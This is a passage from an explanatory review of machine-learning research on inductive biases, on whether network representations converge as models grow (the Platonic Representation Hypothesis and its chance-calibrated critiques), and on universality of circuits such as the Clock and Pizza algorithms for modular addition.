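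Only some departures from a Gaussian distribution have this effect. *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields* (2025) analyses a single-neuron model and finds that the outcome depends on the pixels' excess kurtosis, which measures how often they take extreme values compared with a Gaussian variable. Under certain conditions on the data, the neuron learns a local filter if the excess kurtosis is sufficiently negative, and does not if it is sufficiently positive. A pixel that is black or white with equal probability has the lowest possible excess kurtosis, −2.

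Unlike built-in locality, learned locality could still work after the pixel shuffle that makes a convolutional network's local patches useless. A fully connected network could learn the same filters over pixels that used to be neighbours, wherever the shuffle moved them.

### Invariance as a trainable setting

A network can also learn how much invariance it should have. *Learning Invariances in Neural Networks* (Benton et al., 2020) introduced Augerino, a method that applies random transformations to each input and averages the network's predictions. Training adjusts the range of the transformations, such as the largest angle of rotation, along with the weights.

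Minimizing the training error alone does little to widen the range, since a network can often fit its examples without any invariance. Augerino therefore adds a reward for a wider range. For handwritten digits, the range can grow until turned sixes start to look like nines and the rising error outweighs the reward. The network can thus tolerate slightly tilted writing without also tolerating half a turn, which no group of rotations allows. In experiments, Augerino recovered the correct invariances, including partial ones, from training data and improved predictions for molecules and images.

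The result depends partly on choices that are not learned from the data. *Invariance Learning in Deep Neural Networks with Differentiable Laplace Approximations* (2022) shows that Augerino has difficulty learning partial rotation of digits and that the outcome varies with the strength of the reward. Augerino also assumes that a larger parameter means more invariance. With the parameter replaced by its reciprocal, Augerino no longer learned the correct invariance, while the paper's own method learned it either way. In both methods, a person still chooses which transformations the network may try.

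### What limits a transfer

A bias can be moved only to a network that can compute the functions the bias favours. A perceptron can take on the bias of a convolutional network, because a convolution is one setting of a fully connected layer's weights. But no starting weights, guide or data will make a permutation-invariant network sensitive to the order of its inputs, or let a recurrent network copy more distinct strings than its state has possible values. The guided recurrent network was probably well below that limit, so better training could still improve its copying.

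Moving a bias out of the architecture also usually turns it from a restriction into a preference. A convolutional layer applies the same filter everywhere throughout training, whereas a perceptron that starts with equal weights wherever the convolution would share them can learn different ones. This flexibility helps if the bias is wrong, but it also allows the kind of overfitting that Well and colleagues found.

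Moving a bias into weights or data also takes extra computation or memory. McCoy and Griffiths trained their LSTM on 25,000 practice languages before training it on a real one. Guidance requires running a second network on every batch for as long as the guide is connected. A fully connected layer that has learned to act as a convolution still has to store and multiply all its separate weights.

Moving a bias does not make it unnecessary. In meta-learning, the bias comes from the choice of tasks, and Ebtekar and colleagues' argument about evolution applies to those tasks too. Moduli from 1 to 20 are 20 examples of a pattern and do not determine how it continues at 21. A person would expect the remainders to keep rising to m − 1 before returning to zero, but that expectation is an inductive bias, and the meta-trained networks had acquired a different one.

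## Do the representations of different networks converge as models grow?

Guidance makes two networks' representations more alike by training one to resemble the other. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that, without such guidance, networks' representations also converge on a shared statistical model of reality as the networks become larger and more capable, even when they differ in architecture, objective and training data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In the analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and the world behind them is the reality. If the hypothesis is right, the architecture affects how efficiently a network reaches the shared representation, but not what that representation is.

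### Two ways to score similarity

Researchers compare two networks' representations by looking at how each network relates the inputs to one another. Comparing the vectors number by number would be uninformative, because they may have different lengths and the third number in one need not correspond to the third in the other.

The mutual k-nearest-neighbour score measures whether two networks agree on which inputs are close together. Let N(i) be the set of k inputs closest to input i in the first network's representation, and N′(i) the same for the second. For n inputs, the score is the average overlap,

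(1/n) Σ |N(i) ∩ N′(i)| / k.

CKA, which served as a training signal in guidance, uses the similarities of all pairs instead. Subtract each network's average vector from its representations, and let K(i, j) be the dot product of the vectors for inputs i and j in the first network, and K′(i, j) the same in the second. The linear version is

CKA = Σ K(i, j) K′(i, j) / √(Σ K(i, j)² · Σ K′(i, j)²),

where each sum runs over all pairs. Both scores run from 0 to 1, but they can disagree sharply. Suppose a network places four photographs at the corners of a rectangle, with a cat by day and a cat by night on the left, and a dog by day and a dog by night on the right. The two animals are 10 units apart, and day and night are 9 units apart. The table compares this network with two others that use the same layout but different distances.

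| Cat to dog | Day to night | Mutual nearest-neighbour score (k = 1) | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 90 | 9 | 1 | 0.78 |

The network in the first row has almost the same geometry as the original, but the nearest neighbour of the cat by day is now the dog by day instead of the cat by night. The network in the second row stretches the original geometry ninefold in one direction, yet every photograph keeps its nearest neighbour.

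### The evidence for convergence

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models. They grouped the models by performance on a standard set of image tasks and calculated the average mutual nearest-neighbour score within each group. Models in groups that could solve more tasks had more similar representations, while weak models differed from one another in many ways.

They then compared vision models with language models, using images from Wikipedia and their captions. The score measured whether images that were neighbours in the vision model's representation had captions that were neighbours in the language model's. A language model's score rose roughly linearly with its ability to predict text. Language models that agreed more with DINOv2, a vision model trained without any text, also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics. CLIP, another vision model, scored highest, but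 its agreement with language models is less surprising because it was trained on images together with their captions.

Even so, the highest score in the comparison was only 0.16, so a typical image and its caption shared between one and two of their ten nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with large differences still to explain. Some of the gap is due to information missing from the captions, since more detailed captions raised the score.

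### Three proposed causes

The first proposed cause is that capable models have to solve many tasks. Suppose a network must report whether a four-bit string contains at least one 1. Its representation only has to separate 0000 from the other 15 strings. If the network must also report whether the string contains at least two 1s, at least three, and all four, the representation has to separate all five possible counts. Each added task rules out some of the representations that were good enough before.

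A second reason to expect convergence is capacity. If a best representation exists for a given objective, a small network may be unable to compute it, and two small networks with different architectures may learn different substitutes. Larger networks of either architecture are more likely to be able to compute the best one.

The third is the preference for simple functions that many networks have even before training. A large network could solve its tasks in many complicated ways, and this preference would steer it away from them. Huh and colleagues also suggest that the preference is stronger in bigger models. But in Teney and colleagues' random networks, the preference did not get stronger with width.

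### The argument from co-occurrence

These causes would lead networks to a common representation, but they don't determine what it is. Huh and colleagues work out what it would be in an idealised world made up of a sequence of separate events. A camera turns each event into exactly one image and a writer turns it into exactly one word, and no two events share an image or a word.

A learner in this world receives pairs of images and has to tell whether the two events happened close together in time or at unrelated times. It gives every image a vector, and the dot product of two vectors serves as its score for "close together". This is contrastive learning, the type of objective that SimCLR uses. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the best dot product for events a and b is, up to a constant,

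log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))],

where P(a, b) is the probability that a pair of nearby events consists of a and b. This quantity is the pointwise mutual information of a and b. It is positive if they occur together more often than chance would predict, and negative if they occur together less often.

For example, suppose rain and sunshine each make up half of all events. Of the pairs of nearby events, 40 per cent are rain and rain, 40 per cent are sunshine and sunshine, and each mixed order makes up 10 per cent. The pointwise mutual information of rain with itself is log(0.4/0.25) = 0.47, and that of rain with sunshine is log(0.1/0.25) = −0.92. A learner that reads the words "rain" and "sunshine" encounters the same percentages as one that receives images, so the best dot products are the same for both, up to a constant, and reflect how the events themselves occur together.

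The argument depends heavily on the one-to-one assumption. If the writer used one word for drizzle and downpour, no text model could distinguish them, although an image model could. Conversely, no photograph conveys the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues accept that the proof fails in such cases and suggest the weaker claim that the information two kinds of input share limits how closely their representations can agree.

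There must also be vectors whose dot products match the formula's values. Suppose rain and sunshine tend to alternate, so that mixed pairs make up 80 per cent of nearby pairs. The formula then gives −0.92 for each event with itself and 0.47 for the two together. The squared distance between two vectors equals the sum of their dot products with themselves minus twice their dot product with each other. Here that would be 2 × (−0.92) − 2 × 0.47 = −2.78, but a squared distance can't be negative, so no such vectors exist. Huh and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the world is smooth enough.

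Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) object in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* that nobody has shown this assumption to hold for real data. They add that representations have at most a few thousand dimensions, while the table of co-occurrences covers billions of items. A good match would therefore require the table to have a very simple structure. CLIP and similar models also learn a scaling factor for their dot products, which changes the best solution, and it is unclear how the argument applies to language models that are not trained contrastively.

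The strongest support for the argument comes from colour. Huh and colleagues derived one arrangement of colours from how often they occur together in small photographs, and others from language models trained only on text. Arrangements from both sources resembled the one that matches human perception. But colours are an unusually favourable case, because a short word and a patch of pixels can carry much the same information about them.

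### What unrelated representations would score

A mutual nearest-neighbour score of 0.16 is low, but it is about 16 times what two unrelated representations would score on average. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) calculated this chance level in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. If two networks' neighbours are unrelated, each of the k neighbours in the second network has a probability of k/(n − 1) of being among the k neighbours in the first. The expected score is therefore k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 for k = 10 and n = 1,000.

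CKA has a higher chance level, which rises with the width of the representation (the number of values in each vector). When there are many values and few inputs, accidental correlations add up. If two unrelated representations each have d independent, normally distributed values per input, their CKA over n inputs is about d/(n + d). In the comparison of vision and language models, d/n ranges from 0.19 to 8, which would put the chance level between 0.16 and 0.89. Real representations have correlated values, so their chance levels are lower, but wider models still tend to score higher just because they are wider.

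Depth can also inflate similarity scores. Researchers seldom know which layers of two networks to compare, so they try every pair and report the highest score. If each pair independently had a 5 per cent chance of passing some threshold by accident, the chance that at least one would pass would be 40 per cent with ten pairs and 99 per cent with a hundred. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the pairs are not independent and the chance rises more slowly, but it still rises. Since larger models are usually both wider and deeper, their scores can rise with size even if their representations have nothing in common.

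Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by shuffling. They keep the images in order and randomly reassign the captions, using the same shuffle in every layer, then search all pairs of layers again for the highest score. Each shuffle leaves the width, depth and internal structure of both networks intact and destroys only the pairing between inputs. After many shuffles, they take as a threshold t the score that only about 5 per cent of shuffles exceed, and convert the original score s to

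max((s − t)/(1 − t), 0).

If s is 0.60 and t is 0.50, the calibrated score is 0.20. A perfect score stays at 1, and anything below the threshold becomes 0.

They applied this method to 204 pairs of vision and language models, with 1,024 images and captions. The table shows how each score correlates with the language models' ranking by capability. Procrustes distance measures how closely one representation fits onto another after the best rotation.

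| Score | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry was therefore an effect of width and depth, but the convergence in neighbours was not. A version of CKA that depends only on the distances between nearby inputs showed no agreement after calibration. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods, a claim they call the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. It is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, because networks with the same overall geometry must have the same neighbourhoods, but networks with the same neighbourhoods can differ in overall geometry.

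### Relations and distances

Unlike the mutual nearest-neighbour score, CKA covers all pairs of inputs, not just close ones, and depends on numerical similarities, not just on which inputs are neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that either difference could explain why the trend in one score survived calibration and the trend in the other did not. To separate the two explanations, the paper adds a score that covers the whole set of inputs but ignores distances.

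This score uses the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. A tree for n inputs has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of links that two networks' trees have in common. Unrelated representations would score about 2/n, or 0.002 for 1,024 inputs. On the same 204 pairs of models, the score was above chance for every pair after calibration and generally rose with model size, much as the nearest-neighbour score did.

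You and colleagues then made both scores depend on distance. They rescaled the distances in each network to make them comparable, and gave each shared neighbour or link a weight of

exp(−|log D − log D′| / τ),

where D and D′ are its lengths in the two networks. A smaller τ makes the test stricter. If the lengths differ by 10 per cent, the weight is 0.91 for τ = 1, 0.39 for τ = 0.1 and almost zero for τ = 0.01. The table shows how much of the average calibrated score remained.

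| τ | Nearest neighbours | Spanning tree |
|---|---|---|
| No distance requirement | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A stricter test lowers any score unless the distances are identical, so the fall alone is not evidence against convergence. The rise in both scores with model size also flattened as the test became stricter, which is more informative. The networks increasingly agreed on which inputs belong together, but much less on exactly how far apart they are. Their distances were still related, however. At τ = 1, about 86 per cent of the nearest-neighbour score would remain if all shared neighbours' distances differed by about 17 per cent.

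The spanning tree is only a partial test of global structure. If no two distances are equal, the tree links each input to its nearest neighbour. One link can do this for at most two inputs, so at least half of the links join an input to its nearest neighbour. This overlap may help explain why the two scores ranked the 204 pairs of models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.968. You and colleagues acknowledge that the tree captures only one form of global structure and that others may behave differently.

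Results from brain recordings do not fit the pattern. In *The Platonic Brain*, Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues (2026) compared 14 models trained on EEG, which records electrical activity from the scalp, using recordings of six people watching a television series. They calibrated by shifting one recording in time instead of shuffling it, because brain activity changes smoothly and a random shuffle would make the chance level too low. Models whose representations better predicted standard properties of the signal agreed more with models from other families, whether agreement was measured by nearest neighbours or by CKA. Their agreement with language models rose with predictive performance only when measured by CKA, the reverse of what Gröger and colleagues found for images and text.

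This study is small, and its measure of ability may partly explain the result. Models that all preserve the same few properties of a signal, such as its strength in each frequency band, will have similar representations for that reason alone. The study still shows that trends in CKA do not always disappear after calibration.

### Shared attributes as an explanation

Bangachev and colleagues offer an explanation of why networks might agree on neighbours but not on distances. They assume that each input has a small number of attributes and that a network represents it approximately as

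Σ mᵢaᵢ + noise,

where the sum runs over the input's attributes, aᵢ is the direction that the network uses for attribute i, and mᵢ is the strength it gives to that attribute. The attributes belong to the input and are the same for every network, while the directions and strengths depend on the network's architecture and training.

A picture of a dog running on a beach and a picture of a dog sleeping on a beach share two of their three attributes. If a network represents the attributes as perpendicular directions, each with a strength of 1, the cosine similarity of the two pictures is 2/3, or 0.67. In a second network that gives "dog" a strength of 2, it is 5/6, or 0.83. A picture of a car in a street at night has a similarity of zero to either dog picture in both networks. The two networks therefore place the same pictures close together but differ in how similar those pictures are.

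To test this, Bangachev and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on 30 representations of captioned photographs. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each vector as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set, here between 32 and 128 out of 16,384. The researchers then compared the lists of active directions instead of the original vectors. The mutual nearest-neighbour score rose for most pairs of models, especially when one was an image model and the other a text model. The exceptions were mainly pairs of models for the same kind of input.

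The result supports the idea that networks share attributes, but part of the gain may come from removing whatever all inputs have in common. The experimenters discarded directions active for more than 10 per cent of inputs, and in a separate test, just subtracting each network's average vector raised the score for every pair.

The noise term predicts that networks should agree more on inputs that are common in their training data. In a test on English words, text models agreed more on frequent words than on rare ones. The drop in agreement for rarer words was roughly in line with one over the square root of a word's frequency, which is how sampling error usually behaves.

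Some of the rise in similarity with width may also be a real effect, rather than the accidental correlation that shuffling measures. More dimensions leave room for attribute directions that are closer to perpendicular, so the attributes interfere less with one another. Bangachev and colleagues found this trend in the directions their autoencoders learned.

### What untrained networks already share

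Shuffling tests whether two representations are related, but doesn't show where the relationship comes from. Suppose every transformer, trained or not, places two sentences close together if they share many words. Any two transformers would then agree on which sentences are neighbours. Shuffling the sentences would destroy this agreement, so it would count as genuine in the calibrated score, even though it came from the architecture and the test sentences without any learning.

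This starting point can be measured by comparing untrained networks with one another. Usama and Chang (2026) made this comparison in *Convergence Without Understanding*, a study of 16 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. The comparison with untrained networks covers the 14 models with up to 14 billion weights and uses 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness.

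| Score | Untrained networks | Trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.864 | 0.612 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | 0.592 | 0.435 |

Usama and Chang infer that transformers start out very similar and that training makes them less so. They attribute the similarity that remains to the shared architecture and statistics of language, and do not consider it evidence of convergence on a model of reality.

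The CKA figures cannot support this conclusion because they are not calibrated against chance. Language models of this size typically have representations a few thousand values wide. With 800 inputs, the formula d/(n + d) gives a chance level of 0.71 for 2,000 values and 0.83 for 4,000, which is close to the untrained networks' score of 0.864. The trained networks are just as wide, but their later layers average only 0.274, so their chance level must be lower, probably because training concentrates their activity in fewer directions. The gap between the untrained networks' 0.864 and the trained networks' 0.612 could therefore be largely a difference in chance levels.

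The nearest-neighbour scores are much harder to dismiss, because their chance level is only about 0.01 and does not depend on width. Untrained transformers really do agree on more than half of their neighbours. One likely reason is that attention with random weights is spread almost evenly over the text. The resulting vector is close to an average of random word vectors, so inputs that share many words are close together.

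Trained networks could score lower than untrained ones even if everything the trained networks share is learned. Training could replace one shared set of neighbours, based on common words, with another based on meaning, and the total score could fall as a result. To test whether the agreement is learned, researchers would have to measure how much of it remains after accounting for the untrained networks' neighbours. The averages also don't show how similarity changes with size. Under the Platonic hypothesis, similarity among trained networks rises as they grow, and that rise could start below the untrained level.

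The study's figures also contain an unexplained inconsistency. The trained models have an overall CKA of 0.612 but score between 0.83 and 0.90 on subsets of the same problems. Each subset has only about 200 problems, which raises the CKA expected by chance, and the figures may also cover different layers.

The results on the subsets are evidence against a simple link between similarity and success. The models' representations were more alike on problems that most models got wrong (a CKA of 0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830), and the nearest-neighbour scores differed in the same direction. The subsets are similar in size, so the number of inputs does not explain the difference. In mathematics the pattern was reversed, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, whereas models can reach the right answer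 to other questions in different ways, but they did not test this.

Several studies had found that larger language models predict brain activity better. Lin and colleagues then paired each trained model with an untrained one of the same architecture and width. When they counted only what the trained model added to the untrained one, the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed, according to *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, a review of 25 brain-scanning studies (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025). A similar control for comparisons between networks would show whether learned agreement grows with size.

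### Comparisons that isolate the architecture

To find out whether different architectures lead to the same representation, researchers need to vary the architecture while keeping the training data and objective fixed. The main comparisons above do not do this.

| Comparison | Architectures | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| 78 vision models (Huh and colleagues) | varied | different, as are the objectives |
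| Vision and language models (Gröger and colleagues; You and colleagues) | transformers on both sides | images for one side, text for the other |
| EEG models (Waehner and colleagues) | five families | different, as are the objectives |
| Trained language models (Usama and Chang) | transformers that differ in details | different |
| Untrained language models (Usama and Chang) | transformers that differ in details | none |

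The comparison of vision and language models is strong evidence that very different data can lead to partly similar neighbours. But it provides little evidence about the effect of architecture, since all 17 vision models and the language models are transformers. The first comparison includes different architectures, but its strong models may resemble one another because they learned from similar images.

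Bangachev and colleagues tried to separate such influences statistically. For all 435 pairs of their 30 representations, they predicted the similarity score from the models' size, depth, width, release date, amount of training data and type of input. Similarity was higher when both models had trained on a lot of data, and when both were recent. This analysis cannot show what the architecture contributes, because the predictors did not include the type of architecture and many of them vary together.

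The brain comparisons by Conwell and colleagues and by Gokce and Schrimpf came closer, because they included different architectures trained on the same images, but they compared each network with a brain and not with the other networks. A direct test would train convolutional networks, transformers and perceptrons of several sizes on the same images with the same objective, and compare which images each network represents as neighbours before and after training. If agreement between the families rose with size and exceeded the agreement between their untrained versions, the similarity could not come from a common architecture.

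## Do different networks use the same features and algorithms?

Two networks can have similar representations and still compute in different ways. Suppose two recurrent networks report whether a string contains an odd number of ones. The first flips a single memory value each time it reads a one, while the second counts the ones and then checks whether the total is odd. If each network's last layer has one vector for "odd" and another for "even", their CKA at that layer is 1, the highest possible score. But only the counting network will fail once the total exceeds what its memory can hold.

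Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find such differences by studying a network's weights and activity. They look for features, and for circuits, which are small groups of features and the weights that connect them.

### The universality claim

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three claims that they called speculative: that features are the basic units of neural networks, that weights connect features into circuits, and that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. The third claim became known as universality.

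Olah and colleagues found units that respond to curves, and others that respond to a boundary between fine and smooth texture, in four vision models (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network). They described this evidence as anecdotal. All four networks are convolutional, so they provide little evidence about other architectures.

They also warned that two features can be highly correlated and still differ in an important way. A fur-texture detector and a dog-body detector would respond to many of the same photographs, but a fur coat would activate only the first. To establish universality, researchers would have to identify the same features in several models and then find the same pattern of weights connecting those features. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* still treats the extent of universality as an open question.

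### Adding on a circle

Modular addition became the standard test case because small networks can learn it perfectly and researchers can check every possible input. The task is to add two numbers, divide the sum by a fixed number and give the remainder, as on a twelve-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1.

A network can do this by placing the numbers around a circle. With a modulus of 12, each step is 30 degrees, so 10 lies at 300 degrees and 3 at 90 degrees. The network stores each angle as its cosine and sine, which gives (0.50, −0.87) for 10 and (0, 1) for 3. It can then add the angles x and y with two identities from school trigonometry:

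cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 10 + 3, these give a cosine of 0.87 and a sine of 0.50, which is the position of 1 on the circle. To choose an answer, the network gives each candidate at angle z the score cos(x + y − z). The score is 1 for the correct answer, 0.87 for its neighbours and −1 for the number opposite.

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this method the Clock algorithm. Nanda and colleagues had already described it in a transformer. The algorithm requires multiplying one input's values by the other's, which attention makes possible.

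In the Pizza algorithm, the network averages the two vectors and does not need this multiplication. The average is their midpoint, which usually lies inside the circle. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre, at half the angle of the answer.

| Sum | Answer | Midpoint | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 1 | 1 | (0.93, 0.25) | 0.97 |
| 5 + 8 | 1 | (−0.68, −0.18) | 0.71 |
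| 10 + 3 | 1 | (0.25, 0.07) | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 | 8 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 2 + 8 | 10 | (0, 0) | 0 |

The first three midpoints lie on the line at 15 degrees, although the midpoint for 5 + 8 is on the other side of the centre. The network can treat both sides alike by using absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU units. It also has to double the angle of the line, and |cos t| − |sin t| is close enough to cos 2t to do this. For 10 + 3, the method gives roughly (0.18, 0.09), a point at about 27 degrees. The nearest number on the circle is 1, at 30 degrees.

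The last two rows of the table show the weakness of this method. The midpoint of two opposite numbers is the centre, whatever their sum, so the network cannot distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8. A second circle that places each number at twice its ordinary angle can help, because 1 and 7 then occupy the same position and their midpoint is on the edge of the circle. Trained networks use several circles with different multiples of the angle, called frequencies.

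### Clock or Pizza?

Zhong and colleagues trained two one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had constant attention, so it added the information from both positions with equal weight.

In the Clock algorithm, the score for a correct answer does not depend on the distance between the two inputs, but in the Pizza algorithm it falls as their midpoint approaches the centre of the circle. One measure of this dependence is 0 if distance accounts for all the variation in correct-answer scores and close to 1 if it accounts for very little. It was 0.17 for the network with constant attention and 0.85 for the one with ordinary attention. When the experimenters isolated single circles in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in its output scores, and the Clock formula about 75 per cent.

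They then trained many transformers with a mixture of the two kinds of attention,

αM + (1 − α)J,

where M is the learned attention matrix, J is the constant one, and α is the attention rate. At low rates most circular networks used Pizza, and at high rates most used Clock. The switch came at a higher rate in wider networks. Some networks seemed to combine the two algorithms.

Networks that differed only in one attention setting learned different algorithms from the same data, which looked like a counterexample to universality. However, the comparison covered only networks whose number vectors formed nearly perfect circles. This condition held for 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers and 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. The other networks arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and their algorithms remain largely unexplained.

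### Two replies from 2025

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock, Pizza and the solutions in perceptrons are versions of one scheme. In all of them, most first-layer units approximately compute

cos(fa + φ) + cos(fb + φ′)

before the nonlinearity, where a and b are the inputs as angles, f is the unit's frequency, and φ and φ′ are shifts.

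The scheme resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. Suppose a number between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder alone leaves 13 candidates and the second alone leaves seven, but only 10 satisfies both. A set of numbers that share a remainder is called a coset.

A prime modulus such as 59 cannot be split into smaller factors, but a unit's frequency still defines a circle, and the unit responds to numbers that are close together on it. McCracken and colleagues call a set of such numbers an approximate coset. Each frequency gives more weight to a different set of possible answers, and every set includes the correct answer.

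They also proved that a network needs few frequencies. Suppose it scores each possible answer by adding up m cosines with randomly chosen frequencies. Their theorem implies that five frequencies for a modulus of 59, or nine for a modulus of 5,900, are enough to give at least a 90 per cent chance that the correct answer's score exceeds every other score by more than m/10. In experiments with perceptrons and both kinds of transformer, the number of learned frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, as the theory suggests.

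The architecture still affects how many frequencies a network uses. A perceptron with one hidden layer and no learned number vectors uses nearly all the available frequencies, which number about half the modulus. Adding learned vectors or a second hidden layer reduces this to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, challenge the distinction between Clock and Pizza more directly. They treat all first-layer units with the same frequency as a group. If the two shifts φ and φ′ are equal in every unit, the group's activity depends only on the sum of the two input vectors. This sum is twice the midpoint used in the Pizza algorithm, and its possible values form a disc. If the shifts vary independently, the activity preserves both input vectors, and the possible pairs of inputs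 form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found the disc in both kinds of transformer, including two trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of Clock and Pizza. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in each. Across hundreds of training runs, the shifts had almost the same distribution in both architectures. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock representation is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

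A perceptron that received the two vectors side by side, instead of their sum, learned the torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count this as the same class of representation, because a linear projection turns the torus into the disc. But the projection discards information. On the twelve-hour clock, it merges 1 + 7 with 2 + 8, which are separate points on the torus. It also merges 3 + 10 with 10 + 3, which is harmless because the order does not affect the answer. In this case, the architecture influenced which distinctions the first layer kept.

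### The level of description

Whether these networks use the same algorithm depends on how much detail the description includes.

| What the description includes | Comparison of transformers with constant and ordinary attention |
|---|---|
| The particular frequencies | vary between training runs |
| The effect of distance on output scores | strong with constant attention, weak with ordinary attention in Zhong and colleagues' examples |
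| First-layer geometry | a disc in both |
| General strategy | combining approximate cosets in both |
| Answers | the same when both are fully accurate |

Any two networks that solve the task match on the description at the bottom of the table, so a match there gives no information about their mechanisms. Hardly any two have the same description at the top. A description in between is useful if it rules out something a network could have done. The approximate-coset scheme rules out memorisation, because a network that had memorised every sum would not need the number of frequencies to grow with the logarithm of the modulus.

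The networks' output scores still differ, even though the networks share the disc. Zhong and colleagues measured the final outputs, while the strongest evidence of Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concerns the first layer after attention. Predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong requires the finer description. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, keeping only three circles reduced the constant-attention network's accuracy to 91.4 per cent but left the other network's at 100 per cent.

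### Combining rearrangements

The same disagreement has arisen over other groups, such as the 120 ways to rearrange five cups. Doing two of these rearrangements in a row always has the same effect as one of the 120, and a network can learn to predict which one.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded that networks combine rearrangements by multiplying matrices. A rearrangement of five cups can be written as a matrix, a five-by-five table of zeros and ones that records which cup goes where. Multiplying the matrices of two rearrangements gives the matrix of the combined one. If the network then multiplies the result by the inverse of a candidate answer's matrix, the sum along the diagonal is the number of cups that the candidate puts in the right place. This sum is five for the correct answer and at most three for a wrong one.

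The network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely used a four-by-four version of these tables, which leaves out a redundant dimension. It also used a single number indicating whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps. Together, the tables and this number accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variation in the network's output scores. The Clock algorithm is a special case of the same method that uses two-by-two tables representing rotations.

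Chughtai and colleagues found the method in different architectures and groups, but the matrices varied with the random starting weights. They took this as evidence for weak universality, in which networks share general principles, and against strong universality, in which networks share the same features and circuits.

Stander and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023). According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander's group studied networks trained under the same conditions and found circuits based on cosets instead of matrix multiplication. For example, the 24 rearrangements that move the first cup to the fourth place form a coset. If the first step moves this cup to the third place and the second step moves it to the fourth, a network can raise the scores of those 24 candidates. After the network has done this for all five cups,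 each candidate's score is the number of cups it puts in the right place.

The five-by-five matrices give exactly that score, so the network's outputs cannot show which method it used. Finding the matrices' entries in its activity is also weak evidence, because each entry also indicates membership of a coset. Researchers have to change the internal activity and see what happens to the answer. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* includes such experiments on rearrangements of five and six objects. Chughtai and colleagues removed parts of their network's weights and activity, both parts that their account predicted would matter and parts that it did not.

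McCracken and colleagues propose that approximate cosets unite the results on addition and rearrangements. They present this as a conjecture for groups in general but have not tested the many groups between these two cases.

### Matching features in language models

Nobody can work out every step of a large language model in this way, so researchers compare features instead. Single units are often unsuitable for this because one unit can respond to several different things. Olah and colleagues describe a unit that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Sparse autoencoders avoid part of the problem by describing each activity vector with a few learned directions instead of single units. Their training rewards accurate descriptions and penalises the use of many directions at once.

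Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, trained sparse autoencoders on a transformer and a Mamba model, then looked for pairs of features, one from each model, whose activity rose and fell together on the same text. Most features had a similar counterpart in the other model. The circuits for continuing a repeated sequence were also analogous, although Mamba wrote the information about each token into its state one position later. Mamba is still much worse than transformers at copying long strings, so similar features do not imply equal abilities.

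The number of matches is hard to interpret without baselines. A feature that responds to the word "the" could have a match even in an untrained network, because the word is part of the input. Comparing untrained networks would show how many matches come from the text and the architecture without learning. Comparing two autoencoders trained on the same network shows how many matches the method finds when the networks are identical. Paulo and Belrose (2025) made this second comparison in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* and found that two large autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights shared about 30 per cent of their features. A missing match may therefore be due to the autoencoder rather than the language model.

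If two models with different architectures shared only their training text and learned the same features, this would show that the text was enough to produce those features in both. It would be good evidence that the features do not depend on the architecture, but it would not show whether other text would produce them too.

### Joining layers and translating embeddings

A stricter test is whether one network can use another's representation. In model stitching, researchers connect the early layers of one trained network to the late layers of another, freeze both parts, and train only a simple layer between them. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, found that good image networks with the same architecture could be joined without losing accuracy, even if they had been trained on very different objectives.

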